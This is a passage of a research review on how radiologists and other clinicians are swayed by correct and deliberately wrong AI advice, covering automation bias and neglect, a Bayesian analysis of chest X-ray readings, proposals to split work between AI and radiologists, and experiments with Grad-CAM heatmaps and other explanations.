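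In the first session the radiologists had no AI. In the other three, each image carried the word "Normal" or "Abnormal", and an experimenter read the result aloud. The researchers had made up these results, labelling four cancers normal and eight healthy patients abnormal. They told the radiologists, truthfully, that the AUC was above 0.85. They also said that the hospital would keep the AI result in one session, delete it in another, and keep it in the last, when the supposed AI also drew a box around any suspicious region. The table gives the error rates for the 12 wrongly labelled patients.

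| Session | Cancers not followed up | Healthy patients sent for CT |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with boxes | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong results increased both kinds of error, whatever the radiologists had heard about the file. Keeping the result instead of deleting it had a much smaller effect, which was statistically significant for false alarms (p = 0.03) but not for missed cancers (p = 0.13). Only six radiologists took part, and the researchers excluded one who had not fully believed the cover story. Each false-alarm rate is therefore based on 40 readings, so the difference between 86.0% and 80.5% is about two readings.

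If the difference is real, it complicates the popular remedy of making users feel accountable for their own decisions, which Dratsch suggests in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. A radiologist can feel accountable for getting the diagnosis right, or can worry about being on record as having overruled a machine, which may push her towards agreeing with it. Bernstein and colleagues assume that agreeing with a recorded AI result looks safer if the record later comes up in a lawsuit. Nobody in the experiment could be sued, so it may have put much less of that pressure on them. Hospitals probably keep the AI result in most cases, since Brady and colleagues found that most installations send AI output to the image archive.

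The boxes seemed to reduce the share of missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7%, even though cancers labelled "Normal" had no box. The researchers suggest that boxes on other images let the radiologists put more effort into the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment with heatmaps, a more elaborate display, in which about one in five manipulated cases still led to a biased decision.

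False alarms clearly misled these radiologists, unlike the readers in Nottingham. One reason may be the form of the advice, since a mark with a score of 35 indicates only moderate suspicion, whereas the word "Abnormal" conveys no uncertainty. The decision was also different. The radiologists believed that all the patients were smokers aged 55 to 75, and sending a smoker for a CT scan when in doubt is easier to justify than recalling a healthy woman from screening.

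### Residents

Two experiments published in 2026 tested radiology residents, who are qualified doctors training to become radiologists. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 residents at Ankara University 15 invented breast cases as written reports, without images. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a sentence interpreting it. Every case had two versions, one with a suitable estimate and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points, and each resident saw only one of them.

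Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was suitable and in 45.3% when it was wrong. For cancers, their accuracy fell from 23 of 25 answers to 12 of 25. The accuracy of residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, hardly changed (90.7% and 89.3%). Their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among the junior residents.

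Some residents understood the findings and followed the AI anyway. When the AI's estimate was wrong but the resident had chosen a correct BI-RADS group, the resident's recommended next step still followed the AI in 19.4% of cases. An experiment that recorded only the BI-RADS category would have missed these errors.

The senior residents' resistance is surprising because the very experienced radiologists studied by Dratsch and colleagues chose the correct category for fewer than half of the mammograms with wrong advice. The written cases were probably easier because the report had already described the lesion. A resident who knew the rules could compare that description with the risk estimate and notice the conflict, but a radiologist reading a mammogram has to decide what it shows before she can notice any conflict.

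Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, used real mammograms and a real product, and planted no errors in the AI's output. Ten residents in Craiova, Romania, assessed 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later they saw their answers again, together with the output of BreastView, a program from the French company Gleamer, and could revise those answers.

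Residents changed the BI-RADS category in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%). Of these changes, 131 moved the category closer to the one two experts had agreed on, and 80 (37%) moved it further away. When the software reported no findings, residents lowered 67 categories and raised 12. When it reported high suspicion, they raised 63 and lowered 3.

Residents changed their confidence rating more often than the category. Confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57. In 325 readings, only the confidence rating changed. Residents said they trusted the AI over their own first judgement in 83% of these, and only 5.5% of the changes followed from a finding that the AI had pointed out. No group reread the images without AI, so some of the increase in confidence might have come from seeing them a second time.

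Knowing about AI may not be enough to prevent errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received its normal output. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

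### How far the results apply to practice

Sánchez argues that the experiments by Dratsch's and Chen's teams show that wrong advice can sway readers, but don't realistically estimate how much. This is fair, though inflated error rates are a more complicated problem than they first appear.

The Nottingham test used cases in which the software had missed 14 of 40 cancers (35%). That rate is far above manufacturers' figures, but it is close to the rate for cancers that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues chose at random from women diagnosed within two years of screening. Lunit's software, at a stricter threshold, missed 118 of those 379 cancers (31%), many of which were probably not visible to anyone at the time. The test was unrealistic in how often readers met a miss. If 0.7% of screened women have cancer and the software misses 31% of the cancers, a reader will meet one miss in about 460 mammograms,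 compared with one in four in the Nottingham test.

It isn't obvious which way this distorts the results. Readers who see many errors may grow suspicious of the software, so the experiment could understate how much they would rely on it in a clinic. Hall quotes radiologist Paola Clauser's editorial about the Nottingham experiment, in which she warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good system may overlook a change in its performance after a software update. People also tend to miss rare targets. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, accurate computer aids reduce this tendency, but inaccurate ones lead to more missed cancers.

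The high share of cancers in the test sets also distorts the readings made without AI. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues could measure this because hospital radiologists had already read the same mammograms in ordinary screening, with a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%. In the test, where half the women had cancer, radiologists working without AI reached 81% and 67%. The researchers suspect that the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more willing to recall women. Some of the cancers that readers found unaided but missed with AI may therefore be ones they would also have missed in ordinary screening without AI. Two-thirds of the women in the Nottingham test had cancer, so this could also explain part of its 32-point fall.

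Another weakness of made-up advice is that researchers can attach a wrong suggestion to an image that no actual product would get wrong. Rates of harm look lower when researchers count how often advice overturns a correct initial judgement. In Aubreville (2026), *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, once alone and once with AI. The AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. The 80 harmful changes among the Romanian residents come to 3.6% of all their readings. Neither rate is directly comparable with a fall in accuracy on cases chosen because the advice was wrong.

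These results are less certain because the experiments had few readers. The Nottingham study tested ten readers, who had little experience of reading with AI, and used one company's software. No patient's treatment depended on their answers. In practice, readers might concentrate harder because a missed tumour could harm someone, or less when they are tired at the end of a long list.

Testing readers only with wrong advice also reveals little about whether AI helps overall, and it cannot detect automation neglect, because a reader who ignored every suggestion would do very well. The main evidence that AI can help overall comes from MASAI, a Swedish screening trial that Sánchez also reviews. Almost 106,000 women were randomly assigned to AI-supported reading or to ordinary reading by two radiologists. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in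 both groups. The software presumably made mistakes, and some may have misled radiologists, but the gains were larger than the losses.

AI can help radiologists find more cancers overall even if every AI miss has the full effect measured in the Nottingham experiment. If the software misses 5% of cancers and each miss lowers the reader's chance of finding the tumour by 32 percentage points, readers will miss an extra 1.6 cancers in every 100. A 1.7-point improvement in detecting the other 95 would offset this. If the software misses 31%, readers will miss about ten more in every 100, and detection of the rest would have to improve by more than 14 points. Gommers, one of the researchers in the Dutch eye-tracking experiment, argues in RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* that the risk from wrong AI information is relatively low because the software performs about as well as radiologists.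 The arithmetic supports her argument for tools that miss few visible cancers. A hospital would need to know its own tool's miss rate, and how often its radiologists disagree with the tool, before relying on that argument.

Physicians may be no more easily misled by an AI than by a person. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were better at correcting the AI than at correcting a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

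Almost all of this evidence comes from radiology and pathology. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for sonographers, found no experiment that gave them deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning. If the Nottingham pattern holds in cardiology, wrong reassurance from an AI-ECG should be harder to catch than a wrong measurement on an echocardiogram.

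## Experiments on how radiologists weigh an AI's probability

Experiments with planted errors cannot show whether radiologists make enough use of good advice. To find that out, researchers have to work out how much each AI output should have changed the radiologists' judgment and compare that with how much it did.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how 227 professional radiologists weigh an AI's probability. No earlier experiment of the kind included as many. They first circulated the paper in 2023 and last revised it in August 2026.

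### The experiment

The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford under four conditions. They saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), with an AI's predictions, or with both. The predictions came from CheXpert, a 2019 research model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the image to give a probability for each finding on a list.

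For each finding, the radiologists moved a slider to the probability that it was present, then decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The slider records changes in their estimates, such as from 20% to 30%, that a yes-or-no decision would not show.

Before the radiologists began, the researchers explained how the model had been developed and showed them accuracy figures and 50 example X-rays with the model's predictions. The radiologists also had to answer a set of questions correctly, including one on what a prediction of 80% means. Any mistakes they made later are therefore unlikely to have come from not knowing what the number meant.

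Of the 227 radiologists, 159 read 60 patients once each, 15 in each condition. Another 33 read 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without AI and then again with it. Because the last two groups, 68 radiologists in total, read the same patients with and without AI, the experiment could show how the AI's prediction changed an individual opinion.

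Most chest findings have no definitive test, so five experienced chest radiologists also read every X-ray, with the clinical history but without the AI. A finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with these specialists. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (something other than air fills part of the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

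### No average gain from a good tool

Measured against the specialists' standard, CheXpert had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining its prediction with a radiologist's own probability raised the AUC to 0.88, so the two together contained more information than either alone.

The table gives the average results in percentage points. If the specialists considered a finding absent and a radiologist gives it a probability of 30%, the gap between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict is 30 points.

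| | Gap to the AI's probability | Gap to the specialists' verdict | Time per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray alone | 21.2 | 22.6 | 154 seconds |
| Change when the AI's predictions are added | −4.0 | +0.3 | +6 seconds |
| Change when the clinical history is added | −0.1 | −0.9 | +8 seconds |

The radiologists moved their probabilities towards the AI's predictions, but they came no closer to the specialists' verdict and took slightly longer. The clinical history did narrow the original gap, by about 4%. The researchers offered some participants, chosen at random, a $120 bonus for accuracy, but it made no significant difference.

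The average combines gains and losses that cancel out. Seeing the AI's prediction improved the radiologists' probabilities when the prediction was below 20% but worsened them when it was in the middle of the range. The AI also seemed to help radiologists who had been unsure without it and hinder those who had been confident that a finding was absent. Some of this second pattern may be random variation, because a radiologist who gives an unusually low probability once will tend to give a higher one on rereading, with or without AI. Grouping cases by the AI's prediction avoids that problem.

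CheXpert's advantage over the radiologists depends on whose readings are used as the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the five specialists' readings with the average opinion of the other participants, who had seen the clinical history, the AI was more accurate than only 43% of the radiologists. The lack of an average benefit from the AI is more robust, with effects ranging from 0.6 points better to 1.9 points worse across six alternative analyses.

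### Comparing the sliders with Bayes' rule

Since extra information should not harm a reader who combines it correctly, the losses in the middle of the range mean that the radiologists made some mistake in combining the AI's prediction with their own view. To identify it, Agarwal and colleagues used a version of Bayes' rule with two adjustable weights:

log(odds with AI) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds without AI)

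With both weights at 1 and the right likelihood ratio, this is Bayes' rule. If b is smaller than d, the reader gives the AI too little weight relative to her own opinion, which the paper calls automation neglect. If b is larger than d, the paper calls it automation bias.

The estimation has four steps:

1. The radiologist's slider without AI gives her own odds for each finding.
2. A machine-learning program learns to predict the specialists' verdict from the radiologist's own probabilities and the AI's predictions together. Its result stands in for the correct answer, given everything that both of them detected. Dividing the correct odds by the radiologist's own odds gives the likelihood ratio she should have used.
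3. A second likelihood ratio leaves out the radiologist's view. It compares how common the finding is at that AI prediction with how common it is overall. A reader would use this ratio if she treated the AI's prediction as independent of her own.
4. The researchers test which ratio, and which values of b and d, best reproduce the slider positions that the same radiologist chose with AI. Because any single reading contains some chance error, they use other radiologists' readings of the same X-ray to correct for it.

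The ratio that ignores the overlap fitted far better, scoring 3 on the paper's measure of misfit, compared with 29 and 32 for two versions that took the overlap into account. The weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for the radiologist's own opinion. The radiologists therefore gave the AI's prediction too little weight and wrongly treated it as independent evidence, although both opinions came largely from the same image.

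These errors can offset each other. In the earlier example of a radiologist who starts at 10%, the correct answer was 25%, and ignoring the overlap gave 50%. If she applies the estimated weights to the full likelihood ratio of 9, she reaches 20%, which is close to the correct answer despite her errors.

In other cases she moves in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of all patients have a finding, and 30% of those for whom the AI predicts 30% have it. On its own, that prediction is evidence for the finding. But this radiologist has already noticed a shadow and put the chance at 40%. Among X-rays with such a shadow, a prediction as low as 30% may be more common when the finding is absent than when it is present. If the correct likelihood ratio is 0.7, she should lower her estimate to 32%, but with the estimated weights she raises it to 47%.

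Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the independent ratio pointed in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and in those, seeing the AI's prediction increased the gap to the specialists' verdict by 4.2 points. In another 52.4%, the ratio pointed in the right direction but was too strong, and the gap grew by 3.2 points. In the remaining 25.1%, it was not too strong, and the gap shrank by 9.5 points. The average of these changes, weighted by how often they occurred, is close to zero. The grouping depends partly on the unaided readings, so chance could again explain some of the differences.

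Giving the AI too little weight could not by itself have caused the losses. A radiologist who adjusts her estimate in the right direction, but not far enough, still ends up closer to the correct probability than she began. When the researchers simulated radiologists who made only this error, AI help improved their results across the whole range of predictions. Losses in the middle of that range appeared only when the simulated radiologists also ignored the overlap.

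The estimate of automation neglect is less certain than the estimate of the overlap error. It treats the probabilities radiologists gave without the AI as accurate, although findings they rate at 10% may be present 20% of the time. When the researchers adjusted these probabilities to match how often findings were present before estimating the weights, the weights became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist, which indicates almost no neglect. The version that ignored the overlap still fitted best. The researchers also had not preregistered this part of the analysis.

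A radiologist who knows what an AI's probability means and how accurate the tool is can still misuse the probability if she does not allow for its overlap with her own reading.

### Who gains from the AI

The average effect was close to zero, but 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI on the two main findings. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), Yu, Moehring and colleagues examined 140 of the participants and found that neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit.

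This is compatible with the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than beginners. Experienced radiologists who are harder to mislead may also be slower to accept a good correction, so they may not benefit more overall.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked at all 227 radiologists and added a second trait, how well their confidence matched their accuracy. A radiologist who is right on 90% of findings and 92% confident on average has a gap of two points, and is much better calibrated than one with the same accuracy who is 99% confident on average.

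Martin measured accuracy using yes-or-no answers on 15 findings, and it averaged 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Radiologists whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained 0.69 points more from the AI than equally well-calibrated colleagues, and those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 points more than equally accurate colleagues. Martin measured each radiologist's accuracy and calibration on patients other than the one used to measure the gain, so that one unlucky reading could not make a radiologist look both weak and greatly improved.

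The explanation is plausible because a weaker reader has more errors to correct, and a reader who knows when she is likely to be wrong can tell when to follow the AI. But calibration was not predictive on its own, and its effect lost statistical significance when Martin used a more common measure of calibration. Neither trait was a significant predictor in a subsample of 140 radiologists meant to match the earlier study. This evidence is too weak for a department to use in choosing who gets AI help.

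### When the advice is yes or no

CheXpert gave probabilities, but many clinical tools display only a mark or a flag. *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, a July 2026 paper by Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, tested advice without probabilities on 377 members of the US public. Participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and gave the probability that each person was over 21. They then saw whether an AI assistant rated the person as more likely over or under 21, and could revise their answer. The assistant was right 76% of the time, and participants' accuracy rose from 62% to 66%.

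Participants left their answer unchanged in 79% of cases. The largest shifts came when the advice contradicted a firm belief. People who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less moved on average from 2.5% to 31.8% when that was the assistant's answer. Those who had been just below 50% moved by only about eight percentage points.

This is hard to reconcile with the formula that Agarwal and colleagues used, which produces very small shifts when the reader is nearly certain. A simpler rule, in which people keep their belief if it agrees with the advice and otherwise move part of the way towards 50%, matched the average behaviour much better. When Kovach and colleagues fitted a version of the weighted formula, the AI again got less weight than the person's own belief (0.51 compared with 0.78), so automation neglect appears in both experiments.

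Kovach and colleagues told half of the participants how accurate the assistant was, and reminded them of its accuracy for each age group with every piece of advice. This made little difference to how they revised their answers. Judging a stranger's age differs greatly from reading an X-ray, and the participants had no training in either. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that printing accuracy figures next to a flag will by itself change how readers respond to it.

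### How neglect and automation bias fit together

Wrong advice badly misled radiologists in the experiments with planted errors, but radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI too little weight. The same radiologist can be misled by an AI's wrong advice and still give the AI too little weight, even in a single decision.

A radiologist might think there is a 60% chance of a finding and order a follow-up whenever the chance is above 50%. The AI's prediction is strong evidence against the finding, with a likelihood ratio of 1 to 20. If the two opinions are independent, she should lower her estimate to 7%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she lowers it only to 40%. Although she uses only a fraction of the AI's evidence, she no longer orders the follow-up. If the AI has missed a real finding, she now misses it too, which would count as automation bias in an experiment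 with planted errors.

The weights are averages over all cases, and the AI's advice is reasonable in most of them. Planted-error experiments instead count wrong decisions in cases that the researchers chose because the advice was wrong, where giving the AI any weight does harm. The two kinds of experiment also differ in what they mean by "automation bias". Agarwal and colleagues use the term for giving the AI more weight than one's own opinion, which is a much stronger condition than occasionally being misled by it.

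An AI output that slightly shifts a reader's suspicion changes her decision only if she was already near her threshold. This fits the Swedish mammography experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, where nearly all the decisions that radiologists changed to negative had started in the middle grade of suspicion, and the Romanian experiment, where residents kept their original category in about nine readings out of ten.

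The form of the advice probably matters too, because a probability conveys uncertainty that a bare label omits. The face experiment suggests that a bare label can sway even people who were nearly certain. Comparing separate experiments cannot show whether the form matters, because their images, readers and error rates differ. A direct test would give the same radiologists the same predictions, sometimes as a probability and sometimes as a label.

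The weight radiologists give an AI's output also changes over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) found that, in routine use, radiologists at first rejected 30% of the lung clots that an AI flagged, but only 12% by the second year. A radiologist who neglects a new tool may later rely on it too much.

### Giving the AI and the radiologist separate work

If radiologists are bad at combining their own opinion with the AI's, a hospital could stop asking them to do it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which cases should go to the AI alone, to the radiologist alone, or to the radiologist with AI, depending on the AI's prediction. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and tried a range of costs for a missed finding.

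For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. When misses are very costly, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should read without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, it would be best for them to read with AI in most cases once misses were costly enough.

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the paper's authors, and the cardiologist Eric Topol turned this idea into a proposal for hospitals, which RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar says there. The proposal has three models:

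- **AI first.** The AI does the opening part of the work, such as assembling the relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- **Doctor first.** The radiologist interprets the scan, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- **Case allocation.** The AI handles some cases alone, the radiologist handles others alone, and both work on the rest. In screening, for instance, the AI might clear normal scans and pass on only the abnormal ones.

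A hospital could switch between them, for example by having the AI go first on chest X-rays at night and the doctor go first when teaching residents. Rajpurkar and Topol want pilot programmes and a system of clinical certification before hospitals adopt any of this. They are also waiting for AI systems that can do the range of work of a senior resident, and in July 2025 they did not think any existed.

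Case allocation is the most radical model and raises the most concerns. When the AI clears a scan alone, no radiologist checks it for mistakes. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, points out in Knowable Magazine that even an AI that is more reliable on average will make some errors a human would not. The calculation by Agarwal and colleagues also covers only one finding at a time, but a hospital has to decide who reads the whole X-ray, which may show a broken rib even when it is clearly free of airspace opacity.

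The separation may also be incomplete. If the AI clears the easy normal scans, a radiologist who receives a scan knows that the AI did not clear it. She may then expect disease and read the scan differently from the radiologists in the experiment, who had no such hint. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves this out. The AI-first model has a similar weakness if the material the AI prepares already suggests a diagnosis.

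Having the radiologist read the image before seeing the AI's output is easier to defend, because the output can't influence her initial opinion. But it can't help her find something she has overlooked unless she checks it afterwards, and then she still has to weigh it against her own opinion.

The case for having radiologists and AI work separately also depends heavily on one experiment, which used a 2019 model and gave radiologists no feedback on their answers. The gains in the Swedish MASAI trial suggest that the two can work together without losing the benefit. Radiologists might also learn to combine the evidence better if they regularly found out when they had been right to disagree with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues recommend separate work only as long as radiologists' errors in combining the evidence cannot be corrected, and they did not test whether training or experience could correct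 them.

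## Experiments on heatmaps and other explanations

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it came largely from features they had already seen. They might have noticed the overlap if they had known which part of the X-ray raised the AI's estimate, which heatmaps are meant to show. Many people also hope heatmaps will help readers recognise wrong advice, and several experiments have tested this.

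### How software makes a heatmap

One of the most common methods is Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. It works on convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of small filters. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers to more complex ones. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, that records where its pattern appears and how strongly. In *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation*, the researchers applied Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer of their ECG network. For an X-ray the steps are the same:

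1. The network analyses the X-ray and gives a score for a disease, such as pneumonia. The software keeps the feature maps from the last convolutional layer.
2. For every cell of every feature map, the software calculates how much the pneumonia score would change if the number in that cell rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient.
3. It averages the gradients over each feature map, which gives that map a single weight. A positive weight means that the pattern raises the score.
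4. It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and sets any negative total to zero.
5. It enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the X-ray and displays the high values in warm colours.

Suppose there are only two feature maps, with weights of 0.4 and −0.3. At one position their values are 5 and 2, so the heat is 0.4 × 5 − 0.3 × 2, or 1.4. At another position their values are 1 and 4, so the heat is −0.8, which the software displays as zero. The second position seems to have had no effect, although it lowered the score.

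The grid is also coarse. ResNet-50, a widely used network, reduces an image 224 pixels wide to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. The blob on the screen looks smooth because the grid has been enlarged, but it cannot pick out a single speck of calcium.

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022) distinguishes heatmap methods that use feature maps, such as Grad-CAM, from those that trace gradients all the way back to the input and those that alter the input and record how the output changes.

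A heatmap shows where the network responded but not why. Heat over the bottom of a lung could come from pneumonia, an old scar or a tube. The map also doesn't show whether the network was right, because the calculation runs the same way for a false alarm as for a correct finding. Red does not mean a high probability, since software commonly rescales each map so that its hottest point is red even when the score is low. According to *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, slight noise in an ECG can move the heat elsewhere without changing the prediction. The Decoder's *Clinical AI* reports that when researchers tested X-ray heatmaps against a benchmark, the maps were less reliable than people had assumed.

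### An experiment in which heatmaps halved the errors

Filippo Pesapane and colleagues (2026) at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan obtained the most encouraging result, in an experiment described by AuntMinnieEurope. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms first without AI, then with an AI's suggested category, and finally with the category and a Grad-CAM heatmap. The readings were at least a month apart. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers had shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category, which made them wrong but believable.

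In half of the readings with shifted advice, the radiologists saw the suggestion before deciding. In the other half, they decided first and could revise after seeing it. The table shows how often they accepted the wrong category.

| When the radiologist saw the suggestion | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After a first decision | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

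Deciding before they saw the advice protected the radiologists surprisingly little. They gave up a correct first decision about as often as they followed advice they had seen from the start.

The halving is hard to interpret because the heatmap phase always came last. By then the radiologists had read every mammogram twice and used the AI for a whole session, so they may have learned that its category was often slightly off. A fairer design would have given half of them the heatmaps first. The effect is also smaller after statistical adjustment. When radiologists saw the advice before deciding, the adjusted odds of following a wrong category were 0.56 times as high with heatmaps, compared with about 0.38 times as high when calculated from the raw counts in the table.

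The six readers included only two at each level of experience. When they saw wrong advice before deciding, the two least experienced readers followed it in 25 of 60 readings (41.7%) without heatmaps and 12 of 60 (20.0%) with them. The two most experienced followed it in 30.0% of cases without heatmaps, and still went wrong in about one in six manipulated cases with them.

The way the researchers created the errors may also have made the heatmaps more helpful. They changed the category, but the heatmap may still have reflected the network's original output. If so, a radiologist could have noticed that a worrying category came with little heat, or a reassuring one with a lot. When a real product makes a mistake, the category and the heatmap come from the same faulty analysis and are more likely to agree.

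Radiologists also did better with explanations in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, which avoided the problem of order by comparing separate groups. They looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.1% with AI outputs alone and 83.8% with explanations added. The difference is likely between about 1 and 8 percentage points. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the explanations seem to have helped only by preventing false alarms.

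### Experiments in which explanations did not help

An earlier mammography pilot, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), found no such benefit. It tested 92 radiologists on 15 examinations, with a suggested BI-RADS category for each breast. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong by one or two categories. One group could see only the suggestion. A second could also open a heatmap, and a third could open both the heatmap and a bar chart of features that had supposedly influenced the AI, such as the lesion's shape and the patient's age.

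The three groups did not differ significantly in their errors. Across the whole experiment, the radiologists chose the correct category for 78% of breasts when the suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong.

The participants opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they could, most often before looking at the AI's suggestion. But they viewed the bar charts for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.

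Four more groups had all the explanations. Beforehand, one watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, one about its pitfalls, one about both, and one watched no video. Their errors did not differ significantly either, so a general warning about AI appears to give little protection against a particular wrong suggestion.

The pilot has weaknesses too. A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand, so it tested how readers respond to coloured regions rather than to Grad-CAM output. With 92 people in seven groups, about 13 in each, it could also have missed a modest benefit, though it would probably have detected one as large as the benefit in Milan.

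Explanations can make physicians agree faster with a wrong AI. In 2022, researchers ran an online experiment with 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and most of them still in training. Each physician read eight chest X-rays and received a written diagnosis attributed to an AI, which was correct for six patients and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the region that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The others saw a typical X-ray of the proposed disease next to the patient's own. The table shows how often the physicians' final diagnoses were correct.

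| AI diagnosis | Box on the patient's X-ray | Typical X-ray for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes made good advice more useful. For wrong advice, the small difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, since each physician saw only two wrong diagnoses.

The physicians also spent less time on advice that came with a box, about 19 seconds compared with 23. The researchers combined speed and agreement into a measure they call "simple trust", which is high when a physician quickly adopts the AI's diagnosis. Boxes raised simple trust whether the AI was right or wrong. Quick agreement doesn't prove that a physician failed to check, because a box shows her where to look, which makes checking faster. But when the advice was wrong, the faster check evidently failed to catch the error.

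Physicians who saw boxes did not rate the advice as significantly more useful or feel significantly more confident in their diagnosis. A hospital that asked its doctors whether the boxes affected them would therefore probably have missed the effect. Every group in the experiment received some explanation, so it cannot show whether a box is better than no explanation.

### When the heatmap shows that the AI is wrong

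A heatmap should help most when the network relies on something plainly irrelevant. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this case with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, none of whom took part as radiologists. They read the histories, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

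The researchers trained some models to be reasonably accurate and others to be biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows that this model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Half the clinicians saw the predictions with heatmaps, and half saw only the predictions. Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgements.

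| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the points lost to the biased models, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a useful benefit is still possible, but heatmaps are unlikely to recover most of the loss.

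Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the faults obvious and expected clinicians to notice them. Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have. One possible reason is that the clinicians did not know how to read the colours. Jabbour says in the University of Michigan's account that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Radiologists might do better because they interpret images all day, but the hospital clinicians also knew enough about pneumonia to recognise that a heatmap highlighting bone was wrong.

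Explanations in words have similar problems. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists used advice from a large language model. The radiologists performed best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Step-by-step text may help readers even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

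### Can a reader predict the AI's answer?

Most of these experiments measure whether explanations improve diagnoses. *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tested more directly whether people understood the AI. Seven radiology residents and a medical student checked X-rays for a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and tried to predict what an AI would conclude.

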